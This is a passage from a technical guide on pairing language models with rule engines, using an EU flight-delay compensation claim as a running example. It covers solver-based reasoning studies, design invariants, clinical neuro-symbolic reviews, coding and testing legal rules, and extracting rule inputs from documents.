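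An engine with an open-world assumption already separates the cases it can settle from those it cannot. Suppose the office has 100 claims and the rules settle 90. The language model reads only the other ten and notes whether each looks likely to succeed, and why. A staff member then reads the claim and the note and decides. The flight claim would be handled this way if the airline had blamed a bird strike, which none of the four rules covers.

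Every decision the engine makes has a proof trace, and the number of model calls depends on the number of open cases. Recurring staff decisions can become drafts for new rules. The office could let the model settle the ten claims, but these are the hardest ones, and the decisions would have no proof trace.

The dangerous cases are those the rules only seem to cover. The engine returns "unknown" where the rules leave a gap open, but it can't flag a situation that the rule writers never thought of. If the plane had diverted to Faro, for example, the engine might still return a definite answer, and nobody would look at the claim.

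### The model calls a solver as a tool

In a chat, the language model can run the conversation and call the rule engine when necessary. For example, if a passenger writes, "We arrived 3 hours 40 minutes late, is that enough?", the model turns this into a query with a delay of 220 minutes, gets "long delay = true" from the engine and explains the answer.

The engine's answer is correct for the query it received, but that query may be wrong, as it would be if the passenger meant a late departure. The model may also answer from memory without calling the engine, or misreport the engine's result.

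Three research groups developed this direction in 2023. Their systems always ran both parts in a fixed order, so the model could not skip the solver, a program that works out what follows from formal statements. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had a model translate each problem into formal statements and sent these to one of four solvers. For simple deduction they used Pyke, an expert system with forward and backward chaining. They compared the results with chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step in ordinary language. With GPT-4, the results were:

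| Test | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (synthetic deductions) | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| ProofWriter (synthetic, up to five steps) | 68% | 80% | 99% |
| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 71% | 79% | 80% |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75% | 88% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35% | 43% | 33% |

When a translation did not run, the system fell back on chain of thought. Of the law school translations that ran, 40 percent gave a wrong answer. Pan and colleagues also returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could try again. This raised the share that ran from 33 to 40 percent, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 60 to 59 percent. An error message can reveal a grammatical mistake in a formula, but not a translation that confuses "above" with "below".

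*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem ten times, ran a theorem prover on each translation and took the majority answer. With GPT-4, this method got 98 percent right on ProofWriter, 26 points more than chain of thought. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts in natural language, it got 72.5 percent and chain of thought got 75.3, a difference that chance could explain.

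The two methods failed in different ways on FOLIO. The prover often answered "uncertain" because the translation had left out something too obvious to mention. One text stated that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person. With chain of thought, GPT-4 tended to be overconfident. It found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and concluded that the statement was false, when it should have answered "uncertain". An advice office would prefer the prover's errors, since a needless "uncertain" does less harm than a false "no".

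*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into reading the problem, planning the steps and carrying them out. In earlier systems, the model wrote a program, so it still had to plan. In SatLM, the model only writes down the conditions, and the solver finds the steps. On arithmetic problems with several equations, this method reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 43 percent when the model wrote programs. On a general set of school arithmetic problems, the two methods were about equally accurate. The solver can also detect when the conditions contradict each other or allow several answers, so the system can decline to answer. For example, if the model wrote down both 14:10 and 17:50 as the actual arrival time, the solver would report the contradiction.

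Later work has narrowed the argument for using solvers. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that solvers help when a problem has many combinations to search and little unstated information to infer. GPT-4o's score on logic puzzles about who lives in which house rose from 28 percent alone to 72 percent with a solver and a worked example. On deductions from more natural text, its score fell from 82 percent alone to 27 percent with Prolog. The flight case has almost nothing to search, so a solver is more useful there for its proof trace than for its accuracy.

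*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a system that splits problems into parts and sends each to one of four types of solver. With this system, GPT-4o scored 92.1 percent and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored only 8.0 percent, though extra training raised one of them to 41 percent. Newer small models may well do better. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) still describes translation as the bottleneck in many of these systems. It proposes using the solver during training to guide a model towards reasoning steps that establish something new.

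### Five invariants

Handschuh and colleagues require every arrangement in their catalogue to keep five invariants, which are conditions that must always hold:

1. Whatever the model writes is data. If it writes a rule, the engine does not run that rule until a check has admitted it.
2. The system stores every model answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs, so that someone can replay the run.
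3. Rules determine which statements count, which step comes next and when the task is complete.
4. Rules accept a statement on evidence they can check, such as a passage found in the source. The system may record the model's confidence but does not rely on it.
5. A failed call, a reply in the wrong format, an "unclear" verdict and a logical "unknown" remain four different results.

In one comparison system from the hackathon, code between the model and the rules rewrote some of the model's verdicts and recorded "yes" when the model was unreachable. The rules received only the altered verdict, so they treated a failed call as an approval. A less obvious fault is a check whose result is never used, for example when the host records that a passage is missing but no rule reads that record.

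A model that calls a solver as a tool breaks the third invariant, because the model chooses the next step itself. Handschuh and colleagues deliberately left such designs out of the catalogue to keep systems accountable. That is a reasonable choice for an office that has to justify its decisions, but measurements have not yet shown whether it is the right one. The St. Gallen group says that none of its experiments isolates the effect of using rules to reject proposals or of passing on the open cases.

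### Kautz's types

The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, into six types. In his notation, the part outside the square brackets calls the part inside.

A language model alone is "Symbolic Neuro Symbolic", since its input and output are both words. A model that extracts facts for a rule engine is "Neuro | Symbolic". A system whose rules call a model to phrase a decision or propose an action is "Symbolic[Neuro]", and a model that calls a solver is "Neuro[Symbolic]". A system that passes the cases its rules can't decide to a model reverses "Neuro[Symbolic]", so it is closest to "Symbolic[Neuro]". The remaining two types put the rules into the network, either by using them to produce training examples or by building the network from them. Neither type alone leaves a separate rule base that could supply a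 proof trace.

Kautz's types are loose. Handschuh and colleagues list extraction under "Neuro | Symbolic" in one place but elsewhere describe all thirteen of their patterns as "Symbolic[Neuro]". Both labels make sense, because a rule triggers the extraction. Kautz's notation also shows which part of the system calls the other but not which part makes the final decision, which matters more to a passenger whose claim fails.

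### How much authority to give the rules

For the 2026 systematic review *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, researchers screened 3,166 records and kept 21 studies from 18 clinical settings. They found four patterns and ordered them by how much authority the rules or other explicit knowledge had:

| Pattern | Role of the explicit knowledge | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | sets the form of the answer | 9% |
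| Rule-guided generation | guides the model as it writes | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | supplies medical facts | 26% |
| Iterative validation | vetoes an answer or makes the model try again | 40% |

Only 14 of the 21 studies reported a numerical comparison. Their gains ranged from 3.1 to 125.6 percent, with a median of 21.9 percent. The reviewers rated all 21 at high risk of bias, mostly because of weaknesses in the analysis, and only nine studies tested their system on outside data. Iterative validation took 2 to 88 seconds and raised costs by up to a hundred times.

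The reviewers conclude that gains increase with the authority of the symbolic part. Four medians in random order would rise steadily only once in 24 times, so the trend deserves some attention, provided the reviewers fixed the order before they saw the gains. But with 14 studies spread over four patterns, each median rests on only three or four studies, and one unusual study can move it.

The studies also covered different tasks, and the size of a gain depends on the starting point. A gain of 125.6 percent must be relative to the earlier score, because no score can rise by more than 100 percentage points. If the score is accuracy and the comparison system gets a share $a$ of cases right, the largest possible relative gain is

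$$g_{\max} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

If the comparison system is right in 90 percent of cases, the relative gain in accuracy can be at most 11 percent. If it is right in 60 percent, the gain can reach 67 percent. A gain of 40 percent is possible only if the comparison system was right in at most 71 percent of cases. Iterative validation would therefore show larger gains if researchers tended to use it where models did badly, even if it worked no better than the other patterns.

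There are other explanations for the gain. Rules can veto an answer only where someone can state formally what makes it wrong, and tasks where that is possible suit rules anyway. Iterative validation gives the model several attempts, and some of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone.

A fair test would run all four patterns on the same cases with the same model. The invoice experiment comes closer because it tested the model, the code checks and the union on the same invoices. It supports giving rules a veto over payments, though it covers only one synthetic task. The clinical figures are too weak to justify a hundredfold increase in cost.

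### A complete system for gallbladder inflammation

*Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* (Ekingen and Ucdal, 2026) describes a complete pipeline for acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Its rules come from the Tokyo Guidelines, an international standard. For example, the rules classify a case as suspected cholecystitis if the patient has at least one local sign, such as pain in the upper right abdomen, and at least one general sign, such as fever. If a scan also shows signs of cholecystitis, the rules classify the case as definite.

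Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2 each read the case and propose an answer with a confidence score. A separate component extracts symptoms and laboratory values, matches them to the guideline's terms and applies the rules. An arbitration step then weighs the two answers by confidence, rejects any that violate the guideline, estimates the remaining uncertainty and selects the final answer.

Thirty specialists from four Turkish hospitals, working without reference books, answered the same 30 multiple-choice questions as the system. The system got 29 right (96.7 percent), and the best surgeon got 28. Surgeons averaged 82.3 percent, gastroenterologists 78.7 percent and emergency physicians 71.0 percent. The system took about 4 minutes to finish the test, and the doctors took an average of 47 minutes.

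The rules rejected two proposed answers, both with errors that a veto should catch. One graded a case as mild although the patient's white blood cell count was above the limit for moderate disease. The other recommended immediate surgery for an unstable patient with organ failure.

The system's one wrong answer came from the arbitration step. The patient had moderate disease and borderline surgical risk, and the system chose early surgery where the expert panel wanted drainage first. According to Ekingen and Ucdal, the rule for moderate disease separates low-risk from high-risk patients but gives no threshold between them. The rules therefore didn't resolve the case, and the arbitration step made the decision. A system that referred unresolved cases to a person would have sent this one to a surgeon.

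Ekingen and Ucdal did not test either model alone, so their study only allows an estimate of how much the rules contributed. The two models agreed on 27 questions and answered all 27 correctly. Each model's own answer was therefore right at least 27 times, so arbitration and the veto can have added at most two correct answers. The guideline may also have helped the models answer those 27 questions, since the prompt contained its main criteria.

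Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that the panel that wrote the answer key used the same guideline that the system encodes, so the test mainly measured how closely each side followed it. Some of the published figures also conflict. The paper reports one error in each of two disease categories, which would make 28 correct answers instead of the reported 29. It gives the doctors' total as 172 errors, but the figures for the three groups add up to 204.

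### The arrangement for the flight case

The advice office needs the model to read and write, and it needs the rules to determine the sum. It therefore combines extraction, a decision by rules and phrasing, and passes open cases to its staff:

1. The office stores the passenger's email and the airline's letter and records who wrote each.
2. A rule requests a reading of each document, and the language model returns fields, values and passages.
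3. The host checks the passages and stores the answers as receipts.
4. Acceptance rules admit the arrival times and the worn pump as facts. They store "extraordinary circumstance" only as the airline's claim.
5. The engine calculates the delay of 220 minutes, applies the four rules and derives 400 euros with a proof trace.
6. If the result is unknown, the engine derives a question for the airline or passes the claim to a staff member, and the sequence stops there until an answer arrives.
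7. A rule sends the model the sum, the reasons and the voucher offer, and the model drafts the reply.
8. The host checks the draft against the engine's conclusions and returns a faulty one for correction.
9. A staff member reads the reply and sends it.

The system uses the model in steps 2 and 7, but the model does not make the final decision in either step. If the office later wants the system to send demands to airlines by itself, rules will also have to allow or block each action before the host carries it out.

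## Writing and checking the rules

The arrangement for the flight case depends on four rules, which so far exist only as a table in ordinary English. An engine needs them in a notation it can run, and the office needs evidence that the translation is right. Governments call this work "rules as code". New Zealand began it in 2018 with a programme called Better Rules, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and the French public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law. The work usually takes six steps:

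1. Fix the vocabulary, meaning the fields, their units and the values each may take.
2. Write the rules from the source text, clause by clause.
3. Attach to each rule the clause or judgment it comes from.
4. Write test cases with known answers, working from the law and not from the draft.
5. Review the rules, using programs for the faults they can find and a lawyer for the rest.
6. Adopt a version, with the name of the person who accepted it and the date.

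### Fixing the vocabulary

The flight case needs six fields:

```
departure_in_eu    true / false
arrival_in_eu      true / false
distance_km        great-circle distance, not rounded
delay_min          minutes from scheduled arrival to first open door
cause              technical_fault / weather / strike / other
fault_origin       wear / poor_maintenance / hidden_defect / other
```

Several of these lines settle details that could change the result. "Arrival" might mean the landing, the stop at the gate or the opening of a door. In Germanwings v Henning (2014), the Court of Justice defined it as the moment when at least one door opens. A program that rounds distances would treat a 1,500.4 km flight as 1,500 km and set the compensation at 250 euros instead of 400. Hidden manufacturing defects have their own value because, under Wallentin-Hermann, they may be extraordinary circumstances.

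A study from Deakin University and the hospital service Alfred Health in Melbourne gives some idea of how much this step matters. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write triage rules for COVID-19 patients and compared the results with PiMS, a rule set that experienced clinicians had written and two hospitals had used. When the prompt did not name the PiMS variables, only 6 of 20 drafts used fields close enough to run on the patient records. Those six gave the same triage level as PiMS for 1.7 to 26.4 percent of records. When the prompt named the variables, GPT-3.5's average agreement with PiMS under the same prompting technique rose from about 17 to 43 percent, although the researchers had also refined the prompt in other ways.

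### The four rules in code

With the vocabulary fixed, the table from the flight case becomes:

```
rule distance_band         Article 7(1)(b) and 7(4)
  if   departure_in_eu = true
  and  arrival_in_eu = true
  and  distance_km > 1500
  then band = medium

rule delay_threshold       Sturgeon (2009)
  if   delay_min >= 180
  then long_delay = true

rule extraordinary         Article 5(3), Wallentin-Hermann (2008)
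  if   cause = technical_fault
  and  fault_origin is wear or poor_maintenance
  then extraordinary = false

rule amount                Article 7(1)(b), Sturgeon (2009)
  if   band = medium
  and  long_delay = true
  and  extraordinary = false
  then compensation_eur = 400
```

The reference beside each name lets a reviewer compare the rule with its source. It also shows that the delay rule comes from a judgment.

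Like the table, the code leaves out the requirements of Article 3. Such omissions are easier to notice when every provision follows a fixed template. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) uses a template with separate parts for whether a provision applies, whether the facts satisfy it, and what legal effect follows. The part on applicability would stay empty until someone coded Article 3.

### Tests at the boundaries

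Suppose a first draft differs from this code in two lines:

```
  and  distance_km >= 1500     in distance_band
  if   delay_min > 180         in delay_threshold
```

Both errors are plausible. For flights that are not within the EU, Article 7 uses the phrase "between" 1,500 and 3,500 km, which does not settle which distance band a flight of exactly 1,500 km belongs to. Someone who drafted from the revised regulation, which uses "exceeding three hours", would write the second line believing it was correct.

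The flight case cannot expose either error, because 2,300 km and 220 minutes are well past both limits. A boundary test uses the limit itself and the values on either side of it. In the following tests, both airports are in the EU and a worn part caused the delay:

| Distance | Delay | Correct rules give 400 euros | Faulty draft gives 400 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 km | 220 min | yes | yes |
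| 1,499 km | 220 min | no | no |
| **1,500 km** | **220 min** | **no** | **yes** |
| 1,501 km | 220 min | yes | yes |
| 2,300 km | 179 min | no | no |
| **2,300 km** | **180 min** | **yes** | **no** |
| 2,300 km | 181 min | yes | yes |

Only the two tests exactly on a limit tell the drafts apart. (At 1,500 km the airline owes 250 euros, which the office will need another rule to derive.)

Past claims are a poor substitute for these tests. If one claim in 200 has a delay of exactly 180 minutes, the probability that a set of 100 past claims contains no such case is 0.995^100, or about 61 percent. The office would then probably learn of the error from a passenger who wrongly received nothing.

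The tests should also include cases with missing facts. If the letter gives no arrival time, the expected result is "unknown". Sivasothy and colleagues found that the generated triage rules failed to mark incomplete patient data as "uncertain", and they suggest defining that value in the prompt.

### What each notation can check

An engineer could write the same four rules in several notations. For a rule base this small, the main difference between them is which mistakes a program can find before anyone runs a case.

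| Notation | Form | What its tools can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production rules | separate if-then rules, as above | syntax, and in many engines field names and types | two rules that set different sums for one case |
| Prolog | facts and logical clauses | syntax, calls to rules that do not exist, variables that occur only once | values of the wrong type |
| DMN (Decision Model and Notation) | tables with one rule per row | cases that no row covers or that several rows cover | a wrong limit that all rows share |
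| Catala | code beside the text of the law, with exceptions attached to general rules | types, and a clash when two exceptions apply to the same case | an exception that nobody wrote |
| OpenFisca | formulas in the language Python, with values stored by date | expected results in test files, for a chosen date | whatever the test files leave out |

A decision table can expose the error at 1,500 km without any test case. Suppose the office wrote the distance rules like this:

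| Distance | Both airports in the EU | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 km or less | yes or no | 250 euros |
| 1,500 km or more | yes | 400 euros |
| over 1,500 km, up to 3,500 km | no | 400 euros |
| over 3,500 km | no | 600 euros |

An EU flight of exactly 1,500 km fits the first two rows. If the table allows only one row to apply, the checker reports an overlap. This check would not detect the error at three hours, because a table with no payment up to and including 180 minutes and a payment above 180 has no gap or overlap.

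Catala suits legislation because laws usually state a general rule and then add exceptions. In Catala, the airline's duty to pay would be the general rule and extraordinary circumstances an exception to it. The if-then version has to list "extraordinary = false" as a condition of the amount rule. That works for one exception, but the writer has to remember to add any second exception to every rule it affects.

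Writing rules in any of these languages still requires someone who understands the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) traces hand-coded law from a Prolog version of the British Nationality Act, published in 1986, to Catala and OpenFisca, and notes that experts write these systems. For the advice office, a decision table for the sums and ordinary if-then rules for the rest would be enough, and a lawyer can read both without training.

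### Drafting rules with a language model

Few people know both law and logic well, which limits how much law people can code by hand. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes that language models translate, formal systems verify and people adjudicate. Older models were already useful for this translation. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which evaluators judged 60 percent of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation to be at least as good as manual ones.

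The most common weakness of these drafts is missing information. The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which Georgetown University released in March 2025, covers four experiments with US food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid. In one, GPT-4o received official state manuals and answered 19 prompts about each state's rules for each programme, producing 228 answers. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. Average accuracy ranged from 4.16 to 5.00 across the states, but average completeness ranged from 1.74 to 3.16.

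One of the worst answers gave an age of 53 to 59 as a condition for food assistance in Georgia. The model had apparently mistaken a passage about a work programme for the general eligibility rules. A missing condition is more serious in a rule than in a summary because it changes who qualifies. The Georgetown teams concluded that models can extract rules if they receive the policy documents and a good template, that they do better when the policy logic is simple, and that people must review the output.

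A model can also write a knowledge base from memory, without any source text. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start with a topic such as Plato and ask a model for related concepts and the relations between them. A program turns the reply into Prolog facts and repeats the question for every new concept. With at most $h$ new concepts per question and $d$ rounds after the first, the number of questions is at most

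$$Q = 1 + h + h^2 + \dots + h^d$$

so 30 concepts and two further rounds take up to 931 questions. The program then checks the syntax, and an expert can correct the file.

The researchers checked ten random lines for each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. Of these 250 lines, 99.2 percent were correct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 99.6 percent with GPT-4.1. An automatic comparison with the public database Wikidata at first confirmed only 36 of 76 facts. Most of the apparent contradictions arose because the comparison used the wrong entry, such as a film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. After correcting these errors and leaving out facts that could not be confirmed or refuted using Wikidata, the researchers counted 60 of the remaining 62 as correct.

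These figures are weak evidence about drafting the flight rules. The output is mostly encyclopedia facts about famous subjects, such as a birth year or the author of a book, and hardly any of it has conditions. The sample was also used only to check whether the lines present were true, so the check could not detect anything missing. Even 99.2 percent may be too low for a rule base. If each of 41 rules were right with that probability, independently of the others, the chance that all 41 were right would be about 72 percent.

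PiMS has 41 rules, and the models in the Melbourne study fell well short of reproducing them. Sivasothy and colleagues tried eight models with six ways of prompting and repeated each combination ten times. They ran every draft on 3,277 records from 109 patients. The best average agreement with PiMS was 70.71 percent for ordinary models and 81.70 percent for models that reason before they answer. Results varied widely between repeats of the same prompt. Drafts from one Claude 4 Sonnet prompt agreed with PiMS on 2.30 to 85.26 percent of records. Most drafts were also far too short, with a median of 4 to 7 rules for the ordinary models.

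Newer models would probably do better, but the task itself was part of the problem. The models had no guideline to translate and had to guess the thresholds that a group of clinicians had agreed on, so a draft could disagree with PiMS and still be medically reasonable. The advice office has an easier task because its thresholds are in published texts. Where the knowledge isn't written down, a model can help by interviewing experts. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which a model turns an expert's description of a business process into formal rules and asks the expert about anything ambiguous.

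### Drafting at scale

GUIDE, a system from the data company Centific, extracts rules from company guidelines for people who label training data. The rules are instructions for human workers, so no engine runs them, but extracting them is difficult in much the same ways as extracting rules for an expert system. In *GUIDE*, Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 120 documents, and it could process 115 of them. The system stores each rule in a record with 26 fields. A program checks the form of the record, and a language model then scores the rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including clarity and completeness. GUIDE approves a rule automatically only if every score is at least 4.

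GUIDE extracted 3,896 rules that covered 82.6 percent of the source material, so roughly a sixth of the material never became a rule. The hallucination rate was 3.2 percent, compared with 15.7 percent when the same model did the work in one pass without the rule store and the checks. The checks therefore removed most invented rules, but about 125 remained.

Dalmia and colleagues had no correct list of rules to compare with, so these percentages depend on automatic measures and the judging model. They checked that model's verdicts against those of experts on 300 rules, and the two agreed well. This agreement supports the model's verdicts on the rules it was given but cannot confirm the coverage figure.

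The system approved 71.4 percent of the rules automatically. It then used approved rules to write 812 documents, such as work instructions and job descriptions, and approved only 29.8 percent of those. It sent 52.0 percent to a person and rejected the rest. The documents often left out rules they should have contained or did not suit their readers. Someone who approves rules one at a time can easily miss such omissions, because each rule may be fine even when others are missing.

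### Checking a draft before adoption

Language models of late 2026 write better first drafts, as GPT-6's program for tax returns showed, but the office still has to find the remaining errors. Handschuh and colleagues put a checker between the model and the rule base. It rejects a draft it cannot parse or one that draws a conclusion outside a permitted list. It then runs the draft on a copy of the system, using test cases the model never sees. If the draft fails, the checker sends it back to the model with a message. The loop ends after a fixed number of attempts, or earlier if the same message comes back twice. A draft that passes becomes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to adopt it.

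In the test, a model had to write a rule from one sentence, which said that a claim above 500 francs needs a receipt. All five runs ended with a rule that passed six hidden cases. Three runs succeeded on the first attempt and two after one repair. The task was very easy, and with only five runs, a true success rate as low as 55 percent is still compatible with this result.

The model repaired its drafts more often when the error messages explained how to fix the fault. Given the same faulty drafts, its first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all 10 when the message explained that a semicolon, not a comma, must separate the fields. Across 12 policies, messages that named the fix raised the number of drafts repaired within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. An engineer who wants better rules from a model may therefore gain more from rewriting the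 checker's messages than from rewording the prompt.

The St. Gallen group also tried the checker on a decision table for Regulation 261/2004. The checker rejected a draft that had cell entries outside the permitted notation. A later change to the table fixed all six failing cases without breaking any others.

A static check can find some faults by examining the rules without running them on test cases. For example, it can find an unreachable rule, which is one whose conditions can never all hold. In the flight case, a rule that required "band = medium" and a distance under 1,000 km would be unreachable, because the band is medium only above 1,500 km. Handschuh and colleagues planted one fault in each of a series of rule bases, programs and prompts. Static checks on the rules found every structural fault at every size tested, without calling a model.

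Language models did worse as reviewers. They almost always noticed contradictory rules, but in programs and prompts with 64 rules they found an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases. They noticed a missing rule in 3 of 10 rule bases of that size and in none of the programs or prompts. It makes sense to run the static check first and ask a model only about faults the check cannot detect, such as a rule that misstates its clause.

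### Errors that no test case reaches

Suppose a model drafts the distance rule without its first two conditions, so that every flight over 1,500 km falls into the medium band. The draft parses, has no unreachable rule and passes all seven boundary tests, because all seven use flights between EU airports. But for a flight of about 6,800 km from Vienna to New York, it would award 400 euros instead of 600.

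One remedy is to test every combination of conditions. The four rules rest on five basic yes-or-no conditions: both airports in the EU, distance over the limit, delay at or over the limit, a technical fault, and wear or poor maintenance as the cause of that fault. That makes 32 combinations, which a lawyer could review in an afternoon. With 30 conditions, there would be over a billion. Testing all 32 would still not reveal a wrong limit, because each combination includes only whether the conditions are true, not the number used as the limit.

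A second draft can show where to look. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law. They treated each draft as a function that returns true or false, and used a solver to list every combination of facts on which two drafts disagree. In the flight case, let $E$ mean that both airports are in the EU and $D$ that the distance exceeds 1,500 km. The correct rule assigns the medium band when $E \wedge D$ holds, and the faulty one whenever $D$ holds. They disagree when

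$$(E \wedge D) \oplus D = D \wedge \neg E$$

which describes a flight over 1,500 km with at least one airport outside the EU. A language model then turns the formula into a short story, such as a passenger flying from Vienna to New York, and a lawyer decides which draft is right.

Of the 304 pairs of drafts that Vernie and Grabmair could compare in enough detail, about half gave different results for at least one case. This often happened even when both drafts divided a provision into nearly the same concepts, so a reviewer cannot assume that drafts that look alike will give the same results.

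The method cannot find an error that all the drafts share. In the flight case, such an error is likely if every model receives only the text of the 2004 regulation, which grants no compensation for delay. All nine drafts could leave out the Sturgeon judgment, and the solver would still report perfect agreement. Vernie and Grabmair gave their models only the provisions, without case law or guidelines, and list this as a limitation of their study. The office should give the models the relevant judgments along with the regulation, and take some test cases from claims that courts have decided.

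### Terms that resist exact rules

Some disagreements between drafts arise because the law is ambiguous. Vernie and Grabmair's models split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a police system that infers race from faces. The wording of an exception allows two readings, and the European Commission and civil society groups have also read it differently. Better drafting of the rules cannot settle this, so someone has to choose a reading, and the rule base should record who chose it and why.

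Other terms are deliberately vague. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but its wording does not settle whether it covers roller skates. In the flight case, "extraordinary circumstances" and "all reasonable measures" are such terms. Legislators use them because they cannot foresee every disruption, and courts work out their meaning case by case.

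A rule base can include cases that courts have settled. The rule on worn parts encodes Wallentin-Hermann, and another rule could state that a collision with a bird is extraordinary, as the Court held in Pešková (2017). The result should remain "unknown" for any cause that no judgment covers.

"All reasonable measures" is harder, because the answer depends on what this airline could have done on that day, including whether it had a spare aircraft nearby or could have afforded to keep one. No court has ruled that finding a replacement aircraft within a fixed time, such as three hours, is enough. The engine could easily apply such a rule, but a proof trace would make the office's invention look like law. If the office wants a rule of thumb, it should label it as office policy and use it only to sort claims for staff.

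It is safer to make the judgment a field that only a person can fill:

```
reasonable_measures_proven    true / false / unknown
                              set by a staff member, with reasons and date
```

The engine doesn't need this field in the flight case, because the worn pump already defeats the airline's defence. If a bird had damaged the aircraft instead, the result would depend on this field, and the engine would pass the claim to a staff member with only that question to answer.

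## Extracting the rules' inputs from documents

The four rules read fields such as "delay_min = 220", but the passenger's email and the airline's letter contain sentences. A language model usually fills in the fields correctly, but any misreading carries through to the decision. Extraction therefore takes more steps for checking than for reading:

1. List the fields that occur in the rules' conditions.
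2. Define each field and the values it may take, including one for "not stated".
3. Ask the model for each value and for the passage that supports it, copied word for word.
4. Let a program test the form of the answer and search for the passage in the document.
5. Let a rule accept the value, reject it with a reason, or leave the field unknown.
6. Send conflicting values to a second reader or a person.

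### Choosing and defining the fields

Working backwards from the rules keeps the list short. If the office asked for "all relevant facts", the model might return the flight number, the seat and the airline's apology, none of which affects the sum. The rules need only six fields, and some of these are not in the documents in that form. The letter gives two arrival times instead of a delay in minutes, and nobody puts a great-circle distance in a complaint. The office should ask the model for what the documents contain and leave the rest to a program:

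| Field in the rules | What the model extracts | What a program adds |
|---|---|---|
| departure_in_eu, arrival_in_eu | the two airports | looks up their countries |
| distance_km | the same two airports | calculates the distance from their coordinates |
| delay_min | scheduled and actual arrival, with dates | subtracts one from the other |
| cause | one value from the list | nothing |
| fault_origin | one value from the list | nothing |

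The dates are needed when a delay runs past midnight. A plane due at 23:30 that arrives at 02:45 is 195 minutes late, but a program that subtracts the bare times gets minus 1,245 minutes.

A definition should rule out the confusions that are likely in this kind of document:

```
actual_arrival    date and time at which the first door opened,
                  in the local time of the arrival airport;
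                  not the landing and not the departure;
                  "not_stated" if the document does not give it
```

Good definitions may matter more than the choice of model. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 15 models that anyone can download on six sets of medical reports from the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. Models with more than 150 billion parameters scored 0.78 on average, and those with roughly 8 to 27 billion scored 0.77. Only models with 4 billion or fewer did much worse, at 0.57. The difficulty of the fields and how consistently people labelled them affected the scores more than model size or prompting did.

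On the melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.81 against the agreed answers, while two human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.76. If two staff members read the same letter and fill in a field differently, the office should rewrite the field's definition before trying a larger model, which will not help much when people understand the question in two ways.

### Checking values against quotes

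In the design by Handschuh and colleagues, the host searches the document for the quote and also checks whether the value occurs in the quote. If the quote is missing from the document, the acceptance rule rejects the value and stores that reason. If the model returns no value for a field, the field stays unknown. If the call to the model fails, the system marks the document as unread, so that nobody mistakes it for a letter without an arrival time.

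Searching for the value in the quote works for values the model copies, such as "17:50". It doesn't work for categories, because a category like "wear" does not occur in "replace a worn hydraulic pump". For categories, the rule can only require that the quote is genuine and the value is on the list, so it relies on the model to infer "wear" from "worn".

Short quotes can also hide a negation. Suppose an airline wrote, "The delay was not due to a worn part." The quote "a worn part" is genuine but supports the opposite of what the airline wrote. If the office requires the model to quote whole sentences, the model can still make this mistake, but a person who checks the quote will see it.

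A quote test can be too strict for some models. When the St. Gallen group used an open model with 8 billion parameters, the test rejected so many correct values that extraction was right only 45 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the model alone. A small model may read a passage correctly and still change a comma or drop a word when copying it. The office can reduce these rejections by ignoring line breaks and the style of quotation marks. It should not accept approximate matches, because a passage missing the word "not" would still match closely.

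The version with the lower score may still be better for the office, because a rejected value does far less harm than a wrong one. The useful comparison is how many wrong values each version lets through. Rules can also flag doubtful values instead of accepting or rejecting them. *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an eye disease system whose rules do this for each extracted field, though the study covers only a single case.

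### Constrained decoding

A rule can't use an answer like "shortly before six in the evening". The answer has to follow a schema, a formal list of the required fields and the values each may take. The office can describe the schema in the prompt, which doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, or enforce the schema with constrained decoding.

To enforce it, a program works out at every step which tokens could continue a valid answer. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the new probability is

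$$p'_i = \begin{cases} p_i / Z & \text{if token } i \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } Z = \sum_{j \text{ allowed}} p_j$$

Suppose the model has read about the worn pump and is about to fill in "fault_origin". The schema allows "wear", "poor_maintenance", "hidden_defect", "other" and "not_stated". To keep the example small, each value is a single token, and three of the allowed values have a probability of zero:

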